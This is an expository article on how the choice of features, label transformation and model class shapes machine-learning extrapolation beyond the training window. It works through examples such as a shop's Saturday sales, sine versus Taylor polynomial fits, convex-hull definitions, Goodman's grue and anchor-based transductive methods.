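# How the choice of features, labels and model class determines extrapolation in machine learning

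## The basic picture: data, features and prediction outside the training range

In machine learning, extrapolation means prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data. For example, a model fitted to the prices of flats between 30 and 90 square metres extrapolates when it predicts the price of a 400-square-metre house. The model's accuracy on flats is a poor guide to how good that prediction will be. How well a model extrapolates depends largely on three choices made before fitting: which features describe the input, on what scale the model predicts the output (the label), and which functions the model can express. People often make these choices without thinking about them, for instance when they load a spreadsheet into a standard neural network.

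### Learning from examples

Supervised learning starts with examples, each pairing an input x with an output y: a photograph with the word "cat", or a date with that day's sales. An algorithm looks for a function that maps the inputs to something close to the recorded outputs, and the aim is for that function to work on new inputs too. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes this as selection. A designer chooses a set of candidate prediction rules, and the algorithm uses the data to pick one. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing one trial shot from each candidate. Adding candidates makes it more likely that the group includes a good archer, but also that a poor one hits the bull's eye by luck.

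The usual recipe, which *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) sets out, is empirical risk minimisation: take the candidate f̂ with the lowest *training error*,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f̂(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of examples and the loss ℓ grows with the gap between prediction and record (the square of the gap is a common choice). *Test error* is the same average over examples that the algorithm did not use. A low test error suggests, as Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains, that the system has picked up a genuine regularity and has not merely memorised its training pairs. There is a catch, however. The standard theory assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a low test error vouches for the function only where there were data already.

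Most of the terms defined here come from Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. The *data-generating process* is the real rule, including its noise, that produces outputs from inputs. In their set-up, each recorded output is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + ηᵢ, where f is the true function and ηᵢ is a random disturbance. The *training window*, W, is the region of inputs that the training data come from. Test inputs are *in-distribution* if they are drawn the same way as the training inputs, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they are drawn from elsewhere. The OOD error is the average of (f̂(x) − f(x))² over OOD inputs, where f̂ is the fitted model.

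Two processes are *observationally equivalent* if they differ by no more than a small tolerance on W, regardless of how they behave beyond it. A continuation beyond W is *identifiable* if the available data are enough to determine it. A sine wave and a well-chosen polynomial are observationally equivalent when W is short. If the noise is large enough to hide the small difference between them, no test on data from W can reliably tell them apart.

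### The composed predictor

A *feature map*, φ, turns the raw input into the coordinates that the model receives. A *label map*, ψ, puts the output on the scale on which the model predicts, such as a logarithm; it has to be invertible, so that one can get back. The *model class*, M, is the set of functions from features to transformed labels among which training can choose, and h is the function it settles on. Together they give the predictor

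f̂ = ψ⁻¹ ∘ h ∘ φ,

which one reads from right to left: describe the input, predict on the transformed scale, convert the answer back to ordinary units. The triple (φ, ψ, M) is what Aguilar and colleagues call a *structural commitment*, since whoever fixes it has fixed the kind of process they assume.

One example is predicting how long a body takes to orbit the Sun from its distance. Here φ takes the base-10 logarithm of the distance (with the Earth's distance as 1), ψ takes the base-10 logarithm of the orbital period in years, and h multiplies by 1.5. For a body at distance 100, φ gives 2, h gives 3, and ψ⁻¹ turns 3 into 10³, or 1,000 years. The fitted part, h, is a straight line, so all the curvature in the prediction comes from φ and ψ⁻¹.

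Two ways of supplying h recur in the literature on extrapolation. The first is *ordinary least squares* (OLS), the standard way to fit a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the features. OLS computes the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors directly from the formula ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀz, where each row of Φ holds the features of one example and z lists the transformed labels. The model is linear in the features but not necessarily in the input x, so OLS with the features 1, x and x² fits a parabola.

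A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a feedforward neural network. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function σ, such as the rectified linear unit max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP with one such layer between input and output computes h(z) = A₂σ(A₁z + b₁) + b₂, and training adjusts the entries of A₁, A₂, b₁ and b₂ step by step to lower the training error. Freeborn describes the result with rectified linear units as a surface of flat pieces joined at their edges, in effect a very elaborate curve fit. With enough pieces, an MLP can follow nearly any continuous curve inside the training range. Because the class is so flexible, it contains many functions that agree on the training data but differ outside that range.

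### A shop with busy Saturdays

Suppose a shop sells 100 items every weekday and 400 every Saturday, and closes on Sundays. The owner has records for days 1 to 28, where day 1 is a Monday, and wants a forecast for day 34. The day number 34 is outside the range of the data, six days past the last record, but day 34 is a Saturday, and the records include four Saturdays (days 6, 13, 20 and 27).

With the day number as the only feature, plus a constant, the best straight line through the 24 trading days rises by just under two items a day and forecasts 189 items for day 34. With a single feature that equals 1 on Saturdays and 0 otherwise, OLS finds a constant of 100 and a weight of 300, fits every record exactly and forecasts 400. The straight line fits the records badly, but a rule that uses only day numbers can have zero training error and still extrapolate badly. One such rule forecasts, for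 any day, the sales of the recorded day with the nearest number. It gives the right answer for day 34 because the nearest recorded day, day 27, is also a Saturday. But day 27 is also the nearest recorded day to the Friday before day 34 and to every future Monday, so the rule forecasts 400 for those days too.

Whether the forecast for day 34 is interpolation or extrapolation therefore depends on the representation. Using only the Saturday marker assumes that nothing matters except the day of the week, which is false for a shop whose trade grows month by month. An owner who suspects growth may use both features, but then day 34 is again outside the data in one of them, the day number. The marker also doesn't help if the records contain no Saturday. With data from days 1 to 5 only, it is always 0, so any weight on it fits equally well and the OLS formula breaks down because ΦᵀΦ has no inverse.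 The problem in that case is poor *coverage*, the extent to which the training data fill the feature space in which the model will have to predict.

The label map can make as much difference. Say that without leaflets the shop sold 100 items on a weekday and 400 on a Saturday, and that it sold 200 on the one weekday it handed out leaflets. Two models can fit these records exactly but make different forecasts for a Saturday with leaflets. A model that adds effects on the original sales scale forecasts 400 + 100 = 500. A model that adds effects on a logarithmic scale multiplies them on the original scale, so it forecasts 400 × 2 = 800.

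Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained models to predict the formation energy of crystals, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They left out every material that contained a given element and tested the models on those materials. "One-hot" coding gives each element its own yes-or-no feature, so the model has no basis for a prediction about the missing element, just as a model trained on a shop's weekday records has none for Saturday. If the features are instead electronegativity and the period and group in the periodic table, the missing element's values lie among those of neighbouring elements in the training data.

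With descriptions of this second kind, a graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 (it accounted for over 95% of the variance) in 85% of the leave-one-element-out tasks on one large database. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so in 68%. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were consistent exceptions. A language model that received the crystals as text, with element symbols as tokens, did worst in most of the element tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it had no built-in information about which elements are chemically similar. They ran over 700 tasks that looked like extrapolation, but in most of them the test materials lay in regions of the representation space that the training data covered well.

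### The convex hull

Under one mathematical definition, a prediction is extrapolation if its input lies outside the *convex hull* of the training inputs, and interpolation if it lies inside. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In one dimension it is the segment from the smallest point to the largest, and in two it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

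Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, subdivides the region outside the data further, using *hyperpolation* for points that lie off the line, plane or other flat subspace containing all the data. The shop without Saturday records is an example. Another, perhaps, is an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that Freeborn recounts. A network trained on even numbers to return its input unchanged worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8 as a quantity, but its binary form ends in 1, while those of all even numbers end in 0.

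Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the training data, so under the hull definition almost every prediction is extrapolation. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100 that threshold is about ten trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the same intuition: nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so almost every new point lies outside the hull in some direction.

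The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took features that a pretrained image network computes for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and counted how many ordinary in-distribution test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. When they used 10 of the 512 features, 90% were inside, but this dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. They concluded that deployed models extrapolate all the time, and that being outside the hull does not indicate poor generalisation.

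Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier work had measured in the wrong space. On two smaller image collections, an autoencoder (a network that compresses data to a few numbers and then reconstructs it) could reduce the activity of a classifier's last hidden layer to eight numbers, or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The paper also gives a small example in which a change of coordinates alone moves test points outside the hull. The test points start on a line between two training points. When each position is recorded as the responses of two neurons with bell-shaped sensitivity, the points trace a curve that bows away from the straight segment joining the training points, which puts every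 test point outside the hull.

Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and they hardly conflict on the facts. The convex hull is still a poor criterion. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, and a circle shows why one might expect this. Periodic features place inputs on a circle, and no point on a circle lies inside the hull of other points on it. The hull definition therefore counts a new position as extrapolation even when it is very close to a training example. Aguilar and colleagues call prediction with such features interpolation. That usage is sensible, because what matters is whether training data cover the area around the new position.

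### From inductive bias to a single commitment

The idea that learning from data requires assumptions is old. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in learning, now usually called *inductive bias*, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes this definition and illustrates it with toy blocks. A small blue cube stays put on a table and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that prefers size and colour as features will conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while a learner restricted to shape will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the two observations, but they lead to different predictions for a small blue sphere.

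They called this a *representational* bias. The features and the language for stating rules determine which hypotheses are available. A *procedural* bias determines the order in which the algorithm considers them, for instance by trying simple ones first. They added that biases may interact and that few researchers had studied how.

Aguilar and colleagues address that interaction in their 2026 formulation. They do not claim to have discovered the need for an inductive bias. They add a focus on what happens beyond W, and they treat the feature map, label map and model class as one commitment that is right or wrong as a whole. Sine and cosine features suit a periodic target only because the model class favours weighted sums; a model already built out of sines would do as well with the raw input. A sufficiently expressive model class can make up for a logarithm missing from the label map. With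 a *frozen model*, a pretrained model whose weights are not changed, M is fixed and the user can choose only φ and ψ. The three choices together produce one set of candidate functions, {ψ⁻¹ ∘ h ∘ φ : h ∈ M}, so it makes little sense to call φ correct without reference to ψ and M.

The triple improves on a loose list of biases, but it leaves out procedural bias. This omission hardly matters for OLS, which has a unique solution when coverage is adequate, but it may matter a good deal for an MLP. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, argues that an over-parameterized classifier can bring its training loss close to zero in infinitely many ways, which may divide the space outside the hull differently, so the training regime helps determine which extension one gets. Two modellers could therefore choose the same φ, ψ and M, train the same MLP on the same day numbers from different random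 starting weights, and get different predictions for day 34.

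## Why the training data cannot settle the choice

If two networks fit the shop's records equally well but disagree about day 34, the owner cannot tell from the records which is right. To choose between them, the owner needs either sales from later days or a reason from outside the records to prefer one forecast. Any set of training data leaves some such ambiguity. How much it matters depends on the noise in the data and on which competing functions the modeler considers plausible.

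Aguilar and colleagues measure observational equivalence by an average. Two processes P₁ and P₂ meet the definition, with tolerance ε, if

√( E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²] ) ≤ ε,

where E averages over inputs drawn as the training inputs are. The left-hand side is the root mean square gap between the two. Because it is an average, two processes can be equivalent in this sense and still differ a good deal at inputs that the training data seldom include.

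For every process, infinitely many others match it on the training window W. Let b be the right-hand edge of W, and add to any function f the term c·max(0, x − b), which is zero up to b and then rises with slope c. The new function agrees with f on W for every c, so no amount of data from W can reveal c, even without noise. A kink just where the data stop may seem contrived, and ruling out kinks by requiring functions to be analytic (equal to their own Taylor series near every point) helps a little, because two analytic functions that agree on a whole interval must agree everywhere. But two different analytic functions can still be very close on an interval and far apart outside it.

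### The sine and its Taylor polynomial

The standard example in Aguilar and colleagues' paper is the pair sin(x) and

T₉(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!,

the first five terms of the sine's Taylor series. On their test points in [−π, π] the root mean square gap is about 0.0016, or 0.2% of the typical size of the sine itself. On [π, 3π] it is about 230. The sine is zero at π, 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is about 0.007 at π, 12 at 2π and 796 at 3π.

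Both functions are analytic and have short formulas, so a general preference for smooth or simple functions does not obviously favour either. Someone who knows that the data are heights of a point on a turning wheel has an excellent reason to choose the sine, but that reason comes from knowledge of wheels rather than from the data.

### A ceiling on every test

Suppose a modeller knows that the data come from either P₁ or P₂, knows both formulas, and only has to decide between them. There are n observations, with inputs drawn independently from the training distribution on W and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in the outputs. A test T is any procedure, possibly a partly random one, that takes these data and answers 1 or 2. Under Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues,

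min over k of Pr(T = k when P_k is true) ≤ Φ(t/2), where t = √n·ε/σ

and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. The left-hand side is the lower of the test's two success rates. Taking the lower one prevents a test from scoring well by luck: a test that always answers 1 is never right when P₂ is true, so it scores 0, while a coin toss scores 1/2.

The proof first replaces this worst case, the lower of the two success rates, with their average. The lower rate cannot exceed the average, so any upper bound on the average is also an upper bound on the lower rate.

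With the inputs x₁, …, xₙ fixed, the n outputs form one point in n-dimensional space. Noise scatters this point equally in all directions around the centre (P₁(x₁), …, P₁(xₙ)) if P₁ is true, or around (P₂(x₁), …, P₂(xₙ)) if P₂ is true. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no method has a higher average success rate than choosing the nearer centre. This method fails only when noise along the line joining the centres carries the point more than halfway towards the wrong one. That noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the centres are a distance S apart, where S² = Σᵢ (P₁(xᵢ) − P₂(xᵢ))², so the success rate is Φ(S/(2σ)).

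S depends on which inputs the sample contains, so the last step is to average the success rate over samples. The success rate is a concave function of S², meaning that it rises more and more slowly as S² grows. By Jensen's inequality, its average is no greater than its value at the average of S². That average is n times the mean squared gap, so it is at most nε². The average success rate is therefore at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), which is Φ(t/2).

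With n = 200, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, t is about 2.01 and the ceiling is Φ(1.004) ≈ 0.842. Even the best test is therefore wrong at least about 16% of the time for at least one of the two processes. This ceiling is exact if the gap between the processes is 0.071 at every input. The more common derivation uses Pinsker's inequality and gives a ceiling of 1/2 + t/4, which is just over 1 here and therefore uninformative. Aguilar and colleagues note that the proof technique is classical and claim only its application to extrapolation as their own.

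More data from the window raises the ceiling. With the same gap and noise, raising it to 0.99 takes about 1,070 observations. For the sine and its Taylor polynomial, whose gap is only 0.0016, it takes more than two million. The ceiling also applies to cross-validation and to any comparison of losses on W, since these methods use only data from the window.

### When the noise is small

The bound gives no information when √n·ε is much larger than σ, because Φ(t/2) is then practically 1. Aguilar and colleagues concede this, and also that their main toy experiments fall in this regime. Their sine data contain no noise. A second experiment compares x² with an exponential curve on [1, 2]. The curves differ by about 0.19, and there are 150 observations with noise of 0.2. That makes t about 11, so the bound differs from 1 by less than one in ten million. A good test could tell the two curves apart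 almost every time, so errors beyond the window in these experiments do not illustrate the proposition.

They place a third experiment, on choosing between feature maps, in the same regime, but the concession may be too generous for this one. It uses 200 observations with noise of 0.01, so t for the sine and its Taylor polynomial is only about 2.3 and the ceiling is 0.87. Whether noise counts as small depends on the rival function. For a rival that matches the true function exactly on W, such as the one with the added kink, ε is zero and the ceiling is 1/2 at any noise level and sample size.

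What remains when the noise is small is the sheer number of good fits. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* of a model class contains every function whose loss is within some margin τ of the best achievable:

R(τ) = {h : L(h) ≤ L* + τ},

where L(h) is the loss of h and L* is the lowest loss in the class. Precise data may exclude T₉, but polynomials of higher degree can follow the sine on [−π, π] as closely as one likes. Each gain in precision removes some rivals and leaves others.

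In practice, people usually compare a short list of these functions and keep the one that scores best on the window. If the list contains sine features and polynomials of degree 7 and 9, all three fit almost equally well, and random variation in the sample can decide which one scores best. In Aguilar and colleagues' experiment, cross-validation sometimes chose a polynomial even though the data came from a sine. The list may also omit the true process, and then even the best-scoring candidate is wrong.

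A large Rashomon set does no harm if its members also agree outside the window. If the model is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, an error of 0.01 in one weight changes the prediction by at most 0.01 anywhere on the line, because neither feature exceeds 1 in size. If the model is a polynomial, an error of one millionth in the weight on x⁹ changes the prediction by 0.03 at π and by 587 at 3π. The features therefore determine how much small differences inside the window grow outside it. Aguilar and colleagues think that, in this sense, a structural commitment (the choice of feature map, label map and model class) can leave a single continuation where the data allow many.

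### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They argued that these predictors can behave very differently once deployed, and gave examples from fields including medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

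A standard epidemic model shows how training data can fail to determine an extrapolation. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so early case counts can determine the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a recovery rate of 0.1 gives the same early growth as rates of 0.6 and 0.4, but about 94% of the population eventually catches the disease under the first pair and about 58% under the second. The equations are correct in this example and only their parameters are ambiguous, so a correct model class is not enough to determine how the epidemic continues. The data must also cover conditions in which the parameters have separate effects.

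In deep networks the ambiguity can come from the random seed. In experiments run for another purpose, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained the same image network five times, with different seeds, to recognise tumours in tissue from three hospitals. On new images from those hospitals the five runs performed almost identically, with an average AUC (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.998 and a standard deviation of 0.0001. On images from a fourth hospital the average fell to 0.754 and the standard deviation rose to 0.059. Much of the fall in the average is due to differences in how hospitals stain their samples. The spread between runs is underspecification in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, and the scores from the first three hospitals would not have predicted which run did best at the fourth.

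### No Free Lunch

People often explain the need for assumptions by citing the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an algorithm that predicts each morning for three days, from the previous days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2, the same as guessing.

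The weak point is the assumption that every history is equally likely. This amounts to assuming that past days carry no information about future ones, in which case no method can learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no justification for this assumption and keep a more modest conclusion, that no algorithm that takes only data as input does well in every situation where some other algorithm does well.

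They then point out that many standard methods need a second input besides data. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, also needs a set of candidate functions, and there are good mathematical reasons to minimise the training error over that set rather than maximise it. This justification is relative to the model. It shows that the method makes good use of the candidates, but leaves open whether they suit the problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also distinguishes a model-relative justification, which is available, from an absolute one, which is not. In Aguilar and colleagues' terms, the "model" in this argument is the structural commitment.

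Sterkenburg and Grünwald also borrow a point about David Hume's problem of induction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but that doesn't mean they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Tide tables and epidemic forecasts can rest on different assumptions, and each assumption can be disputed on its own evidence.

Proposition 1 and the No Free Lunch theorems describe different obstacles, which have different remedies. Assuming that nearby inputs have similar outputs is enough to overcome the No Free Lunch obstacle, because training examples then carry information about their neighbours. This assumption does not help to choose between the sine and its Taylor polynomial, since both satisfy it. A few observations beyond π would distinguish those two functions, which already differ by 0.56 at 3π/2. Under the conditions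 of the No Free Lunch theorems, extra observations do not help, because each new label is unrelated to those still unseen.

This contrast holds for general restrictions such as smoothness, but a restriction to sine waves would remove the polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues count such a restriction as a choice of commitment. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim that restricting the class leaves the problem unchanged partly a matter of definition.

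### Grue and the ugly duckling

Philosophers reached a similar conclusion before machine learning researchers did. The best-known argument is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from the mid-twentieth century. Call an object *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. In the terms used here, the two hypotheses are observationally equivalent with ε = 0 over a window that ends at that date.

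Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date hidden in its definition, only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". A speaker who grew up with "grue" and *bleen* (its counterpart, with blue and green exchanged) would need the date to define "green", as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise. So if one learner received green and blue as its features and another received grue and bleen, they would make opposite predictions from the same emeralds, even if both preferred the rule with the fewest terms.

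W. V. Quine's influential 1969 response was that natural selection shaped the human sense of similarity, so people tend to start from categories that have worked. This explains why people trust "green", but it helps less with features that no ancestor used. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises this difficulty for deep networks, which can classify images by patterns that people cannot recognise. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that anyone who chooses basic concepts that fit the world poorly, such as grue, should expect bad predictions.

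Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, bases a more recent proposal on measurement. Scorzato notes that a suitable notation can make any theory look simple, because one can define a quantity Ξ that combines all its equations and write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. The proposal therefore requires each theory to list directly measurable quantities, each with a central value and an unbroken range of error, and compares complexity only among formulations that meet this condition. Grue fails the condition at the date of the switch. Scorzato acknowledges that no solution to the riddle has won wide acceptance in 70 years. The proposal seems to decide little between sine and polynomial features, because one can compute both from the same measurement of x.

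The physicist Satosi Watanabe made the dependence on predicates precise in 1969 with the *ugly duckling theorem*, which shows that if all properties count equally, a duckling resembles a swan as much as another swan does. Two swans and a duckling can form eight groups, including the empty one, and each group counts as a property. Exactly two groups contain both swans: the pair of swans and the group of all three. Exactly two also contain the duckling and a given swan. In general, any two of n objects share 2ⁿ⁻² groups.

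The usual reply is that nobody counts all properties equally. Biologists give weight to anatomy and ancestry, and none to membership of an arbitrary list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the theorem as a precursor of one version of No Free Lunch, and their objection to weighting all histories equally extends naturally to weighting all properties equally. Unequal weights avoid the conclusion that all similarity is illusory, but someone has to choose them, which is Watanabe's main point. When a learner is given a fixed list of features, that choice has already been made. For instance, one-hot coding of the chemical elements puts fluorine exactly as far from chlorine, which it chemically resembles, as from iron.

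## The input map: which coordinates the model sees

The features determine whether a new input lands among the training data or far from them, as in the shop's forecast for day 34. A feature map can make extrapolation work by giving new inputs the same coordinates as old ones, by making the target linear so that a fitted line continues to match it, or by replacing each input with its difference from a known example. Each method works only if some assumption about the world holds beyond the training window W.

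### Wrapping new inputs onto old ones

The map φ(x) = (sin x, cos x) places every number on a circle, and numbers that differ by 2π land on the same point. If W is [−π, π], the training inputs fill the circle. A test input of 7 then lands at the same point as 7 − 2π ≈ 0.72, so the model only has to predict at places where it already has data.

The map is right only if the target repeats every 2π. Whatever function h the model learns, h(φ(x + 2π)) equals h(φ(x)), so no model class or amount of training can produce a rising trend from these features. When the target does repeat, a very simple h is often enough. For example, a wave A·sin(x + c) is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights A·cos c and A·sin c. OLS finds those weights from two noise-free observations, unless the inputs differ by a multiple of π.

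Aguilar and colleagues tested this with an MLP of five hidden layers. They trained it on 128 noise-free values of sin x on [−π, π] and tested it on [π, 3π]. They report the average absolute error as a percentage of the average absolute value of the true function, so a model that always predicts zero scores 100%. The table shows models trained on the sine, and its last two columns give the error of the same predictions against the sine and against its Taylor polynomial T₉, which nearly equals the sine on W.

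| Features | Model | Error on W | Error beyond W, truth sin x | Error beyond W, truth T₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | MLP | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| sin x, cos x | MLP | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| sin x, cos x | OLS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| powers of x up to x⁹ | sparse regression | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |

The same network fits W equally well with raw x and with sine and cosine (Fourier) features, but its error beyond W is 155.9% with raw x and 0.3% with the Fourier features. With raw x, its prediction continues smoothly past π and then levels off, which gives a larger error than predicting zero. Two frozen pretrained models also improved when given the Fourier features.

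The last column is a control. T₉ averages over 100 in size on [π, 3π], while a sine never exceeds 1, so any prediction about the size of a sine has an error close to 100%. The Fourier features fail, but so does the MLP on raw x, even when trained on values of T₉ itself (100.5% error), so leaving the input unchanged is no safer than choosing the wrong map. The method that succeeds is sparse regression on powers of x, which keeps only the terms it needs and, when trained on T₉, has an error of 0.0% beyond W.

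The control changes only the function used for scoring. Aguilar and colleagues also fitted sines, cosines and their products to values of the polynomial T₉, and training barely revealed that the periodic features were a poor choice. The normalised squared error was about three millionths on W and 0.998 beyond it.

### Straightening the target

A power law, y = a·xᵝ, becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, because log y = log a + β·log x. We can keep log y as the label and vary only the input map. A straight line in log x then assumes that a given proportional change in x always has the same proportional effect on y. If y quadruples as x goes from 1 to 2, it must also quadruple as x goes from 5 to 10. This assumption fails for a process that saturates or speeds up past some threshold.

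Aguilar and colleagues compared x and log x as inputs for data from x² and from an exponential, 4^(x−1). They used OLS to predict log y, training on noisy values from [1, 2] and testing on [2, 10]. For x², the test error was 3.2% with log x and over 9,999% with x. For the exponential, it was 12.8% with x and 99.8% with log x. With x as the input, the model extrapolates exponentially and greatly overestimates x². With log x, it extrapolates as a power law and greatly underestimates the exponential, which reaches 262,144 at x = 10, where x² is only 100. The first error is much larger because an underestimate can hardly miss by more than 100%, while an overestimate has no such limit.

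Unlike the circle map, the logarithm leaves new inputs outside the training range. On W, log x runs from 0 to 0.69, and at x = 10 it is 2.30. The model still has to extend a line beyond the training range, so straightening works only with a model class that continues lines. The MLP did very well with the circle map, but with log x and log y its error on the power law was 83.3%, hardly better than the 85.1% without any logarithms.

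Taking the logarithm of x shortens the distance to extrapolate. The point x = 10 lies 8 training-window widths past the edge of the window on the ordinary scale and 2.3 on the logarithmic scale, so small errors in the slope grow less. With the value at x = 1 held fixed, an error of 0.05 in the power law's exponent changes the prediction at x = 10 by 12%, while the same error in the exponential's growth rate changes it by 57%.

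### Differences from known examples

Someone who knows neither the period nor the right curve can still make a weaker assumption, that changes work beyond W much as they do inside it. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, turn this into a feature map. They describe each input x by a known training input x′, the *anchor*, and the difference Δ = x − x′. The predictor is

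h(x) = f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + … + fₚ(Δ)gₚ(x′),

a sum of p products in which neural networks supply the functions f and g. During training, the algorithm draws pairs of training inputs and learns to predict the label of one from the other and their difference. For a test input outside W, it picks an anchor whose difference from that input is close to one it met in training. The anchor and the difference are then both familiar, and only their combination is new. The approach is called *transductive* because it compares each test input with particular training examples.

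Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with outputs 1, 2 and 4, and the task is to predict the output at 3. We can write 3 as anchor 1 plus difference 2. From anchor 0, a difference of 1 gives an output of 2, and a difference of 2 gives 4, which is twice as much. From anchor 1, a difference of 1 gives 4. If p = 1, the ratio between the outputs for these two differences must be the same for every anchor, so the prediction is 8. This is correct if the true function is 2ˣ, but 1 + x/2 + x²/2 also fits the training data, and its value at 3 is 7.

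So the choice of p is also an assumption about the world. A sine needs two products, since sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′·cos Δ + cos x′·sin Δ, while T₉ needs ten. Setting p = 2 therefore rules out T₉ without requiring the wave's period to be known, while p = 10 allows both. Among continuous functions of one variable, a finite sum of such products can exactly match those built by adding and multiplying polynomials, exponentials and sine waves, and no others. This family is broad, but it excludes functions with a sudden change of regime.

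Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the test error under three conditions. The true function must have the product form, the training pairs must cover the table of anchors and differences except for the block of new combinations, and all p components must vary in the training data. If the training error is also small enough, the test error is at most the training error times κ²(1 + 64M⁴/s⁴), where κ measures coverage, M bounds the outputs and s measures how strongly the weakest component varies. The bound is loose, since this factor is 640,001 when κ = 1 and M is ten times s. But it does show why a component that hardly varies in the training data is a problem, because s is then close to zero and the factor is very large.

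The method's range is also limited. With training inputs between 0 and 2, neither a familiar anchor nor a familiar difference can exceed 2, so their sum cannot exceed 4. The circle has no such limit. The method also needs inputs whose differences are meaningful when subtracted. Positions and sizes qualify, but subtracting one photograph's pixels from another's doesn't give the amount by which one object is larger. Netanyahu and colleagues tested the method on mathematical functions, on grasping objects of sizes outside the training range, and on a simulated robot reaching for goals in a new region. They report accurate predictions in these settings, where ordinary networks failed.

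*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to whole functions. In its example, a cannon has recorded shots at launch speeds from 30 to 60, and hitting the target needs a speed of 65. An ordinary network levels off at the edge of its data, so the shot falls short. The paper's method takes the whole trajectory at 60 as the anchor and applies a learned shift of +5. The network has to learn how the effect of a shift depends on the anchor. Without air resistance, distance grows with the square of the speed, so going from 60 to 65 adds about 9% more distance than going from 55 to 60.

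Ousherovitch and Wang say that the method works only if the new task is connected to known ones by changes like those seen in training. If air resistance rose sharply above a speed of 60, no pair of recorded shots would contain that change, and the prediction would be wrong.

### Maps that are partly wrong

In practice, a modeller may know that something is periodic without knowing the exact period, or may wrap some inputs and forget others. Aguilar and colleagues studied both errors on a periodic benchmark with d inputs. Training inputs lie between 0 and 2π, and the test adds 2π to every one. The target is

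0.65 × (the average of the sin xⱼ) + 0.35 × (the product of the sin xⱼ).

The exact map gives the network sin xⱼ and cos xⱼ for every input. With this map, a flexible enough network extrapolates almost perfectly when it has enough data. With two inputs and 4,096 training examples, the root mean square error beyond W was 0.008 with the exact map and 0.554 with no map. Always predicting the target's mean would give an error of 0.369.

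They then gave the network sin 0.9x and cos 0.9x, whose frequency is 10% too low, and the error rose to 0.258. Adding 2π to x now moves the features 324° round the circle instead of 360°, so they match those of a training input 40° earlier. The network therefore predicts as though every input were 40° behind its true position. That shift alone would produce an error of about 0.27, which is fairly close to the measured value.

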